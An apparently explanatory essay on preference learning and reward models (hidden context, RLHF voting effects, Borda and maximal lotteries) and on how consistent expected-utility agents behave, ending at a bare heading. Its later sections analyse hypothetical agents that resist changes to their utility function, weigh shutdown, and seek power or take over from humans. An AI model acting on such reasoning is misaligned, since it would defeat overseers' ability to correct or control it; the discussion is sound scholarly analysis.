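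The model goes wrong because it treats everything except travel time as independent random noise for each option, but a commuter who finds the red bus uncomfortable will also find the blue one uncomfortable. The nested logit model corrects this by treating the decision as a choice between car and bus, followed by a choice between colours. If the buses are otherwise identical, it predicts a probability of 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus.

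Similar options usually aren't perfect duplicates, so researchers use data to estimate a number in the nested model, between 0 (duplicates) and 1 (no more alike than any other pair). In Bierlaire's example of 2,544 choices between a non-stop flight and two flights with a stop, the estimate was about 0.55, and the nested model fitted significantly better than the ordinary one. But the modeller has to know in advance which options belong together.

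Luce's condition can fail for a population even if no individual's ranking of the options changes with context. In the bus example, half the commuters may always prefer the car, while the other half always prefer the bus and don't care about its colour. Decoys violate the condition in the opposite way, because a decoy helps the option it resembles, whereas the blue bus takes passengers from the red one.

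Text has the same problem as buses, because almost any message can be reworded without changing its meaning. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared short answers from the language model GPT-3.5 with more informative ones from GPT-4. When most annotators preferred GPT-4's answers, a reward model trained on pairs correctly scored them higher. But a reward model trained on sets of four answers, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, could score GPT-3.5's answers higher even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's.

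The reversal happens because the informative answers split the vote. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators want an informative answer and divide evenly among three. Each of those gets about 23 per cent, while the single short answer gets 30 per cent. The model treats the most frequently chosen answer as the best, so it ranks the short one first. This happens whenever fewer than 75 per cent of annotators want an informative answer. Xu and colleagues consider the flaw much less serious for ordinary pairwise data, where three similar answers can't split the vote.

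### Hidden context

Pairwise comparisons can still mislead if people's rankings depend on something that the reward model doesn't see. Suppose someone uses a chatbot equally often for work and for helping a child with homework. It can give a technical answer (x), a simple answer (y) or a mixture (z), with these utilities:

| | x: technical | y: simple | z: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 3 | 0 | 2 |
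| Homework | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

A system that maximises the average utility always gives the mixture, which is the user's second choice, and gets a utility of 2. This happens even though its averages are correct and it maximises them perfectly. A system that sees the context gets 3 each time, because it gives a technical answer at work and a simple one for homework.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. It may be the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the criterion she was applying or a passing error of judgement. The prompt is an input, so if the user mentions there that the question is for a child, that context isn't hidden. A reward model can therefore respond to context, but only to what developers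 include in its input.

### Counting wins

A real Bradley–Terry fit doesn't even recover the averages in the table. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and each pair compared equally often, it ranks options by their Borda count, which is the probability that an option wins a comparison, averaged over the other options. The strength of a preference doesn't directly affect this ranking.

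If the chatbot's user never makes a mistake, x beats y at work but loses to y for homework, so each wins half the time. The same is true of x against z and y against z. All three answers therefore have the same score, and a system that picked among them at random would average only about 1.67.

Mistakes make the fit better in this case. Suppose that in each context the user chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. She then chooses the mixture over the technical answer 27 per cent of the time at work and 88 per cent of the time for homework, or 57.5 per cent overall. The mixture's fitted score is 0.30 higher than the technical answer's, which ranks the two correctly but understates the true average difference of 0.5. People make more mistakes when their preferences are weak, so the mistakes contain some information about how strong those preferences are.

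In general, comparisons don't contain enough information to recover the averages. If the mixture had a utility of 1 instead of 2 in both contexts, it would still come second in each, and a user who never made mistakes would give the same answers. But the mixture's average would be 1, the lowest of the three instead of the highest. A method that uses only her comparisons must give the same ranking whether the mixture's utility is 1 or 2, so it will be wrong in at least one case. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages, even with unlimited comparisons.

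The Bradley–Terry ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to every option, such as normally distributed noise.

The difference matters when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly high-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users would slightly rather read about something other than grants for low-income students (utility 1 against 0), while the other 20 per cent badly need the information about grants (10 against 0). That information has the higher average utility, 2 against 0.8, but it loses 80 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it lower.

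Averages are not always a better guide, because someone has to decide that the grant is worth 10 to one student and other content is worth 1 to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system could be dangerous if it gave great weight to the most extreme preferences.

### A third colour

Once developers have fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a third option can't change the odds between two others. But the fitted scores themselves may depend on which options were in the training data. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate this with five people and their favourite colours. Two of them prefer red to blue and three prefer blue to red, so blue gets the higher score. The researchers then add green:

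| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Red | Green | Blue |
| Three people | Blue | Red | Green |

Each colour gets a point whenever someone ranks it above another colour. Red gets 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 points, blue gets 3 × 2 = 6, and green gets 2. Red now has the highest score, although nobody has changed how they rank red against blue, and green is nobody's favourite.

Social choice theory has its own version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which rules out this result. It requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. A reward model can violate this version even though it satisfies Luce's.

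Annotators could exploit the violation. If the three people who prefer blue claimed to like green more than red, blue would win with 6 points, ahead of green with 5 and red with 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF gives annotators this incentive to misreport their preferences.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues would replace the Borda count with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that can return probabilities instead of a single winner. The rule chooses a lottery over the options that no other lottery would beat by majority preference. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it gets a probability of 1 with or without green. If majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red by equal margins, each colour gets 1/3. The researchers prove that an existing family of training methods approximates this rule.

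This solves the problem with green, but it doesn't reveal hidden context. In the chatbot example, every comparison is a tie, so the rule permits any mixture of the three answers. The students who need grants would still lose to the majority.

### Helpful and harmless

Hidden context is easy to find in real training data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators compared chatbot responses. In half the comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half separately and on both halves together. The training data for the combined model did not indicate which criterion applied to each comparison.

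They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The jailbreak rate is how often a reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often its scores matched annotators' judgments of which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
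|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness judged helpfulness no better than chance. The combined model judged helpfulness well but scored a quarter of the harmful responses higher than the harmless alternatives, presumably because a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores higher on helpfulness.

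The last two rows show the researchers' own method, distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores to reflect disagreement in the data. In another version, differences between responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. A developer could use a low figure as a warning that something is missing from the data.

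Ranking responses by the average of this range made jailbreaks slightly more successful than with the ordinary model. The improvement came from ranking each response by a score near the bottom of its range, so responses that were excellent by one criterion but terrible by the other ranked low. In the chatbot example, ranking this way would favour the mixture, which is worth 2 in either context, over answers that might be worth 0. The user would still get less than the 3 she could get if the system knew the context.

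### Separating values from biases

Some hidden context is bias, and a reward model should ideally ignore it. This requires distinguishing the parts of people's behaviour that reflect their values from the parts that don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to make this distinction.

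They describe a person as a reward function, which specifies what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into actions. The planner includes all her biases. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose a worker always orders an apple if she chooses after lunch and a Mars bar if she chooses in the late afternoon, when she is hungry. At least five explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
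|---|---|
| Apples | Well, except when hunger misleads her |
| Mars bars | Well, except when a full stomach misleads her |
| An apple when she chooses full, a Mars bar when she chooses hungry | Perfectly |
| A Mars bar when she chooses full, an apple when she chooses hungry | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule: apple after lunch, Mars bar later |

All five predict the same orders, so observing more orders can't help us choose between them. Shah's construction supplies a utility function for any behaviour. Once we allow for mistakes, every utility function fits any behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner.

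When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any full explanation must contain enough information to work out the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The last explanation in the table consists of that program plus a statement that she wants nothing, so it is among the simplest possible. A sensible explanation also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, which makes it longer.

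We also can't use simplicity to tell the third explanation from the fourth, because we can get one from the other by reversing both the reward function and the planner, which takes hardly any extra code. So a system that relied on simplicity could conclude that people want the opposite of everything they try to achieve.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and that nobody can derive these assumptions from behaviour. One of them is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose the best option most often, which fails when they make the same mistake repeatedly. If 90 per cent of employees keep the default insurance plan because comparing plans takes too long, a Boltzmann model with β = 1 assigns the default ln 9, or about 2.2, more units of utility than the alternative.

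People judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, which might also be given to a machine. But they also cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. So asking people which of their choices are mistakes is a reasonable way to get a normative assumption, but their answers may depend on context too.

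The theorem concerns an observer with no information except behaviour. Developers can also use brain research, what people say about their reasons, and their own knowledge of human life. Using any of these requires an assumption about how it relates to values, but some of the assumptions are very plausible. For example, few people would seriously believe that the worker is trying to order the wrong snack.

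### Conditioning on context

The most direct remedy for hidden context is to record the context of each judgement and give it to the reward model as an input, so that the model learns u(x, c) instead of u(x). With the Anthropic dataset, developers could train one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then decide explicitly how to combine them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the context may not be recorded. For example, two annotators may read the same instructions differently without either noticing. Recording more of the context also leaves less data for each context. Ten yes-or-no features create 1,024 possible contexts, so 100,000 comparisons would leave an average of fewer than 100 for each. A model can share information between similar contexts, but developers then have to assume which contexts are similar.

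The finished system has to recognise the context as well. Suppose the chatbot assigns probability q to its user being at work. The technical answer has an expected utility of 3q, and the mixture has a utility of 2. The chatbot should give the technical answer only if q is above 2/3, so a system that is unsure of the context should act much like one that ignores it.

Even with perfect records, a reward model that includes context will learn biases as readily as values. It would learn from the mug experiment that a mug is worth more than twice as much to someone who owns it, and from the beer experiment that a beer is better when a worse one is on the shelf. These predictions may be accurate, but a system optimizing for high scores could show people decoys to make them like its recommendations more. Someone still has to decide which features of the context should count.

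### Partial preferences

Armstrong later outlined a way to build one utility function from a person's conflicting preferences. He starts with "partial preferences", which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. His normative assumption is that these preferences are found in the mental models people use to think about such situations. Because the models are inside the person's head, his own theorem about behaviour doesn't rule out finding the preferences there.

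The procedure has roughly four steps:

1. Find the person's partial preferences, mostly by asking short hypothetical questions that don't put her in an unusual state of mind, and estimate how strong each one is.
2. Group similar preferences and extend each group to situations she hasn't considered.
3. Adjust their weights according to her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.
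4. Add up the weighted preferences to get a utility function.

For example, suppose someone is choosing between giving money to charity and buying a better chair. If generosity has a weight of 3 and comfort a weight of 4, she would buy the chair. If her wish to be more generous raises the weight of generosity by half, to 4.5, she would give the money to charity.

The outcomes in this utility function can include the person's history and state of mind, so it can represent her wish to eat something different from what she ate yesterday. This is a form of redescription, but the evidence for each new outcome comes from how she thinks as well as what she chooses. Armstrong wants a single utility function partly because he expects it to stay more stable than other kinds of preferences in a system that can modify itself.

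He presented this as a research agenda, and much of it is still unsolved. Nobody knows how to read a mental model from a brain and work out what its parts refer to. Questions can also create the preferences they are meant to find. Someone who has never compared tea with coffee may imagine a large coffee and a small tea when asked, and answer accordingly. The procedure leaves many choices to its designers, such as how much a wish to be generous should change the weights. Armstrong hopes that all reasonable choices will avoid disasters, but he doesn't claim that they all lead to the same function.

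### Preferences standing in for values

Most alignment research doesn't attempt anything this elaborate. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to find out what the researchers meant by "values". They started from four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citation count and kept the ones in which values were a central concern. Two team members then scored each remaining paper on 13 questions.

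Of the papers, 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9 per cent based values on principles. About 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, though 90 per cent treated them as measurable, and 87 per cent used utility maximisation as part of their method. A few papers recognised the problem of context. For example, Poddar and co-authors concluded in 2024 that human preferences depend on hidden facts about the user rather than coming from a single utility function.

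The figures are less precise than they look. The researchers report that they agreed about 85 per cent of the time overall, but the rates they list for individual questions average about 70 per cent. They agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, and 84 per cent on whether it used utility maximisation. They agreed only 51 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so we can learn little from their finding that 53 per cent of papers treated values as fixed.

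The choice of starting papers also matters. RLHF involves maximising a learned reward, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge, so a sample built from citations of RLHF papers was bound to contain a lot of utility maximisation. The survey is better evidence about this influential branch of alignment research than about the whole field. Within that branch, it supports the view that researchers usually equate annotators' choices with people's values without arguing that they are the same.

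### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that we stop trying to match anyone's overall preferences. They think learning a reward function suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. For other tasks, they would align each AI system with norms for its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A system that reviews papers for a journal would follow the norms of reviewing, and a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

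Developers would then ask annotators which of two responses better meets a particular standard, rather than which one they prefer. Anthropic's annotators were already doing something like this when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The problem arose when developers trained one reward model on both kinds of judgement as if they expressed the same preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this confusion common.

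A norm can also cover what to do when context is missing. For example, a good tutor finds out who an explanation is for before giving it. A chatbot that followed this norm would ask whether the question was for work or homework, and could then give the answer worth 3. A ranking of the technical, simple and mixed answers doesn't lead a chatbot to ask, because asking isn't one of the ranked options.

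Norms leave some of the earlier problems unsolved. Developers still have to learn from people's judgements what a norm requires in each case, and those judgements may change with the wording of the question. People also disagree about norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that they negotiate, but the outcome depends on who takes part and how much power each person has. A general-purpose assistant also has to fill several roles at once. If a scientist asks it to review a friend's weak paper and help her encourage him, the norms of reviewing and of friendship call for different degrees of bluntness, and the assistant needs some way to decide how blunt to be.

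## What would a consistent, context-independent agent do?

We can work out a good deal about how a consistent agent would behave without knowing what it wants. Such an agent has one utility function u(x) that holds in every context, and it always takes the act with the highest expected utility. We have to define its outcomes beforehand as things like beers, lives and sums of money, excluding the menu, the wording and the agent's role. Otherwise some utility function would fit anything the agent did, and we couldn't use its consistency to predict its behavior.

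### Menus and wording

Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that an expected-utility maximiser chooses by a fixed ranking. That ranking doesn't depend on what other options are available or what the agent chose before. If a cheap beer is worth 5 to it and a better beer 6, it buys the better one. Adding a decoy worth 4 doesn't change its choice, because the better beer is still worth the most, whereas decoys swayed some of the students Huber and colleagues studied.

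A decoy could affect the agent's choice only in an exact tie. If both beers are worth 5 to the agent, it may choose between them in any way, even by looking at the decoy. But a one-cent discount on the beer it didn't choose would then reverse its choice, while a person who found the decoy a real reason to buy might need a larger discount.

The agent ignores its past choices in the same way. Suppose it has paid $50 for a concert ticket and a storm begins. If it would have stayed home with a free ticket, it also stays home with a paid one, since the $50 is gone either way. Many people would go to get their money's worth.

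Rewording the options doesn't change the agent's choice either, as long as it sees that the two descriptions mean the same thing. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, it picks the same programme under both wordings. A long contract could still mislead it about what it was signing, but it would change its mind as soon as it understood the terms.

### Buying and selling

A consistent agent's buying and selling prices can differ only because owning something makes the agent richer. Suppose it has $10,000, values each 1 per cent increase in its money equally, and values a mug as much as a 0.05 per cent increase. It would sell a mug for no less than $5, and the most it would pay for one is about a quarter of a cent less. In Kahneman and colleagues' experiments, sellers wanted more than twice what buyers would pay.

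A consistent agent's buying and selling prices can differ a lot for expensive things. If the agent has $100,000 and values a house as much as doubling its money, it would sell the house for no less than $100,000 but pay no more than $50,000 for it. A gap between the two prices therefore doesn't prove that an agent is inconsistent.

A stricter test rules out wealth effects. After selling the house for $100,000, the agent has $200,000 and would pay up to $100,000 to get the house back, exactly its selling price. It also values a mug the same whether it is selling the mug or choosing between the mug and cash, unlike the sellers and choosers in the mug experiment.

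### A price for everything

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes a creature that is indifferent about whether to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it always wants more blue balls, these preferences are inconsistent. They imply that a red ball is exactly as good as both ten and fifteen blue ones, which would make ten as good as fifteen. The creature might trade fifteen blue balls for a red one in the morning and trade it back for ten in the afternoon, losing five blue balls for nothing.

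If such a creature became consistent, AI Impacts would expect it to value a red ball at exactly 12 blue ones. It would be just as consistent if it valued a red ball at 11 or 14 blue ones, or if it stopped caring about balls and only wanted to ride a dolphin, though that last change would take it much further from its original values.

With the rate at 12, the creature buys red balls at 11.9 and sells them at 12.1, so its efforts no longer cancel out. AI Impacts compares an inconsistent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives, one of whom expands into textiles before another cuts everything outside the main business.

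The same holds for any two goods the agent values, including those that people refuse to trade, such as lives and money. Suppose the agent crosses a street to pick up a $10 bill and estimates the risk of being killed at one in ten million. It then considers losing its life at most about ten million times as bad as gaining $10 is good. To be consistent, it must also accept a one in 100,000 risk of death for a gain it values a hundred times as much. It might still refuse to sell its life for any sum, if extra money is worth less and less to it, but it will always accept some small enough risk of death for money.

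The continuity axiom rules out an agent that puts safety above everything else. Such an agent would give up every comfort it had to reduce its risk of death by one in a billion. A consistent agent may still dislike the very act of selling something, such as a vote, and so demand a higher but still finite price.

### Gambles

A consistent agent passes the Allais test by taking the safer option in both choices or the riskier option in both, whereas most people switch. If it assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing and 1 to winning $1 million, it takes the riskier option both times whenever it assigns more than 1.1 to winning $5 million.

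### Free information

A consistent agent never gives up anything to avoid free information that bears on its decision. I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate the proof with a racehorse called Red Rum. In one state the horse wins, and in the other it loses. The agent can stake $1 to win $1, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. If the horse wins with probability w, the bet has an expected utility of w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1.

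Before deciding, the agent can listen to a tipster for nothing. Let q be the probability that he forecasts a win. The horse wins with probability x if he does, and with probability y if he forecasts a loss. The agent's plans then have these expected utilities, where max(a, b) means the larger of a and b:

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Bet without listening | q·(2x − 1) + (1 − q)·(2y − 1) |
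| Neither listen nor bet | 0 |
| Listen, then do whatever looks better | q·max(2x − 1, 0) + (1 − q)·max(2y − 1, 0) |

For each forecast, listening gives the agent the larger of 0 and the value of the bet. Each term of the last sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term for either of the other plans, so the whole sum is too. The same proof works with more states and acts, because picking the best act for each piece of news can't do worse on average than picking one act for all of them.

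For example, let q be 0.5, x be 0.7 and y be 0.1. Betting without listening is worth −0.2 and not betting is worth 0. Listening is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the agent would pay up to 20 cents for the tip. If x were 0.45 and y were 0.35, the agent would decline the bet whatever the tipster forecast, so the tip would be worth nothing, but the agent still wouldn't pay to avoid hearing it.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

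- The agent maximises expected utility and knows that it will go on doing so with the same utility function.
- It revises its probabilities by the standard rule, replacing the probability of a win with the probability of a win given the forecast.
- Listening costs no money, time or opportunity, and the agent doesn't mind knowing. Someone who hates spoilers has a reason to avoid a free film review.
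- Listening doesn't affect the race or the odds. A bookmaker who offers worse terms to anyone seen with the tipster would break this assumption.
- The possible forecasts don't overlap, and the agent learns exactly which one the tipster made.

Ahmed and Salow use an unmarked clock to show that the last assumption, though it looks harmless, can fail. The clock's single hand points in one of 60 directions, all equally likely. At a glance, the agent can tell the direction only to within one place, so if the hand is at 53, the agent learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. For 60 cents each, the agent can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the number is odd or one that pays $1 if the number is even. If it doesn't look, it values each ticket at 50 cents, so it buys neither.

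If the agent looks while the hand is at 53, it narrows the possibilities to three numbers, two of which are even. The even ticket now seems worth 67 cents, so the agent buys it and loses. The same happens with the odd ticket whenever the number is even. The agent can foresee all this, so it does better not to look. Epistemologists dispute whether evidence can work this way, since the agent would have to receive a piece of evidence without being able to tell which piece it was. If blurred perception does work this way, a consistent agent may sometimes refuse to look.

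People with the usual Allais preferences can have a reason to avoid even clear evidence. In Savage's hundred-ticket version, the options in each choice differ on only eleven tickets, and those tickets present the same decision in both choices. Suppose someone can find out for free whether the winning ticket is one of the eleven. If it is, she would presumably decide the same way in both choices, so in one of them she would take the option she now rejects. In that choice she would rather not know, and might pay $1 to avoid finding out.

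Her defenders can reply that true evidence sometimes misleads, and that a risk-averse person may reasonably decline to take that chance. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find that Good's theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires.

### New domains

Suppose an agent runs a city's road budget and spends up to $3 million for each death it expects to prevent. If the city also puts it in charge of the hospitals, it will spend up to $3 million to prevent a death there too. It may know less about medicine and waste money on treatments that don't work, but it will still use the same utility function to weigh money against lives.

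This makes a consistent agent easy to predict. Ten goods form 45 pairs, and an observer who knows the exchange rates between one good and the other nine can calculate the remaining 36. If a red ball is worth 12 blue ones and a blue ball is worth 3 green ones, a red ball must be worth 36 green ones. People can prefer one bet when choosing between two but put a higher price on the other, so we would hardly expect a person's rates to match across two departments.

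The rates can still change with the amounts, because a tenth house is usually worth less than a first. They can also differ if the outcomes differ in a way the agent cares about, for instance if most patients are children and the agent gives extra weight to young lives.

### Keeping the same utility function

A utility function that is the same in every context could still change over time. Omohundro (2008), whose work began much of this discussion, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification, with some exceptions. Suppose an agent values only paperclips and will make 100 a day for ten days. Its owner offers to replace its utility function with one that values only cakes. The agent expects 1,000 paperclips if it refuses and none if it accepts, so it refuses.

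This conclusion requires a premise about how the agent evaluates the future, which participants in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* spell out:

| How the agent evaluates the change | What it does |
|---|---|
| By today's output only | Doesn't care whether its function changes |
| By whatever function it will have at each moment | Welcomes a function that is easy to satisfy |
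| By its present function, applied to the whole future | Resists the change |

All three agents could choose consistently among mugs and gambles. The last one resists a change to its utility function only if it also understands what the change will do, can prevent it, and judges that preventing it is worth what it would have to give up. It may even want a change that serves its present function. Suppose its owner is 95 per cent likely to switch it off at once for caring only about paperclips. Refusing to change would then yield 50 paperclips on average, so it would do better to accept a mixed function under which it would make 300.

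Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. In one of their examples, which a critic in the discussion simplifies, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, the wall stays unpainted, but on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't failing to pursue any goal she has.

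The critic answers that she goes wrong on the first day, when she still has the goal and gives up the means to achieve it. This answer seems right for an agent with a utility function over whole histories. If a history with a blue wall is worth 1 and one without it is worth 0, pressing the button has the higher expected utility at the moment of choice. The paper's argument is stronger against the broader claim that anything with a goal, in any sense, must try to keep it.

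### Seeking power

Most goals require physical and computational resources. From this, Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, infers that rational systems with very different goals will develop subgoals related to acquiring those resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Tarsney makes the idea precise by treating power as the range of results an agent can bring about. He then asks what an agent would do if we knew nothing about its utility function, so that each outcome was equally likely to be its favourite.

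Suppose one position lets the agent produce outcome A or B, and another lets it produce A, B or C. There is a one-third chance that C is its favourite, in which case it takes the wider position. Otherwise both positions offer its favourite, and it picks between them at random. So it takes the wider position two thirds of the time.

Some resources improve an agent's chances of success whatever its goal, so almost any expected-utility maximiser would strictly prefer to have them. For example, if more computing power would raise an agent's chance of success from 60 to 80 per cent, the agent would risk immediate failure to get it. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, it would accept any risk below 25 per cent, because at 25 per cent its overall chance of success would be 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, the same as without the extra computing power.

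Real positions are rarely so easy to rank, since each offers something the other lacks. Tarsney compares two kinds of power over ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the remaining nine at about 8 per cent each.

| Agent | Can eliminate one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
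|---|---|---|
| Finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Finds one outcome perfect and nine terrible | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The table gives each agent's expected utility, with perfect outcomes worth 1 and terrible ones worth 0. The easy-to-please agent wants the power to prevent, and the hard-to-please one wants the power to promote. We can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing more about its utility function. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power avoids this problem.

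The prediction is firmer when an agent could gain something close to absolute power, which would secure nearly any outcome it liked. Even then, it may hold back if its prospects are already good, if the attempt has serious downsides, or if it dislikes the act of seeking power. An agent's power also doesn't always come at others' expense. Tarsney imagines friends so deferential that any of them could choose everyone's pizza toppings, so each has complete power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's gain is usually at least partly another's loss.

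In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that writers often infer "the agent will pursue power" from "power would help with this goal". Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Predicting a catastrophe requires the much stronger premise that agents will pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. An agent that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned, but that gives it no reason to pursue power to that degree.

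Whether this stronger premise holds for a consistent agent depends on the agent's exchange rates. Suppose it values each paperclip at 1 and leaving humans in charge at a million. It leaves humans in charge if taking over would gain it only half a million paperclips, but takes over if it would gain two million. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping". But if the total value of paperclips levels off at half a million, no number of them is enough to make the agent take over. Catastrophic power-seeking therefore requires both a real opportunity to take power and a utility function in which the gains can outweigh everything that counts against doing so.

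### When the function leaves something out

A consistent agent will give up any amount of something its utility function omits for the smallest gain in something the function includes. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that a future not shaped by human values in detail would contain almost nothing worthwhile, and that losing a single value could be enough to cause this. Without the human dislike of boredom, a mind might replay one ideal experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discoveries, might generate only the feeling. A mind whose values omitted conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them.

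The loss from omitting a value depends on how the values combine. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of effort between pleasure (p) and variety (v), and the result is worth √(p × v) to people, so that neither is worth anything without the other.

| What the agent maximises | Pleasure | Variety | Worth to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(p × v) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| p^0.6 × v^0.4 | 60 | 40 | 49 |
| p | 100 | 0 | 0 |

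The agent with slightly wrong weights does almost no harm, while the one that ignores variety destroys everything. If the result were instead worth √p + √v to people, ignoring variety would only reduce its worth from 14.1 to 10. Yudkowsky's examples are all cases where ignoring one value destroys everything. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports a similar observation by Katja Grace, that these are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong.

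The argument for a more general fragility uses a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a good measure tends to stop being good when people aim at it. In ordinary life, pleasure usually comes with friends, work and variety, so an agent that compared ordinary lives by their pleasure might choose well. A much more powerful agent could search through every possible arrangement of matter, and the most pleasant one might have none of those things. Carlsmith points out that this isn't a proof, because someone still has to explain when and why the link between the two functions breaks down.

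Carlsmith also asks why the argument wouldn't apply to people. Some of his friends approve of experience machines, or of repeating the best experience for ever. At the extreme, classical utilitarians would aim for as much bliss as possible, while negative utilitarians, who care about preventing suffering, would aim for nothingness. If any small difference in values makes a future worthless, most people's ideal futures are worthless to one another. People might converge if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith considers this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. He still thinks that many humans would produce a future far better than paperclips.

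This suggests that the extreme outcomes require a combination of a utility function that omits something essential, an agent that pushes the function as far as it will go, and the power to rearrange everything with no one else able to intervene. People with different values have long lived together, but none of them has had that power.

### What consistency leaves open

Such an agent can still care about others and value more than one thing. Its utility function could be √(its own meals) + √(a stranger's meals), so that it cares equally about both of them and each extra meal for the same person adds less utility. With ten meals to distribute, it would give five to the stranger, because √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5 is more than √10 + √0 ≈ 3.2. It can also value novelty, since the outcomes it ranks may be whole histories.

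A consistent agent can also dislike risk. If its utility from $x is √x, a sure $40 is worth about 6.3, while an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 5. But it can't be cautious in quite the way people are. Many people would turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. If an agent with diminishing returns from money turned down that bet however rich it was, its utility from an extra dollar would have to fall by at least about a tenth for every $210 it gained. By the time it was $21,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth now.

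Such an agent would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large, a result that Ahmed and Salow credit to the economist Matthew Rabin. So a consistent agent that treats large bets more sensibly must accept some small bets that many people would refuse.

### Human values in an unfamiliar agent

A consistent agent that valued only friendship, health, fairness and knowledge, and traded them off at rates a thoughtful person had approved, would still seem strange to people. It could tell a friend how many evenings together it would give up to save a stranger's eyesight, and it would act on that figure. It would exchange a birthday present for an identical one and a dollar, unless it valued the present's history. Its choices would change abruptly at thresholds, so it might keep a village clinic open at one cost and close it if the cost rose by a dollar, without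 the reluctance people feel about giving up something they already have.

We also influence one another through context. We remind people of their duties, describe a loss as a chance to start again, or put two options side by side so that one looks generous. This agent would reconsider only if it received information it lacked, such as a reminder of a fact it had forgotten or a moving story that contained evidence.

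## Will advanced AI systems become such agents?

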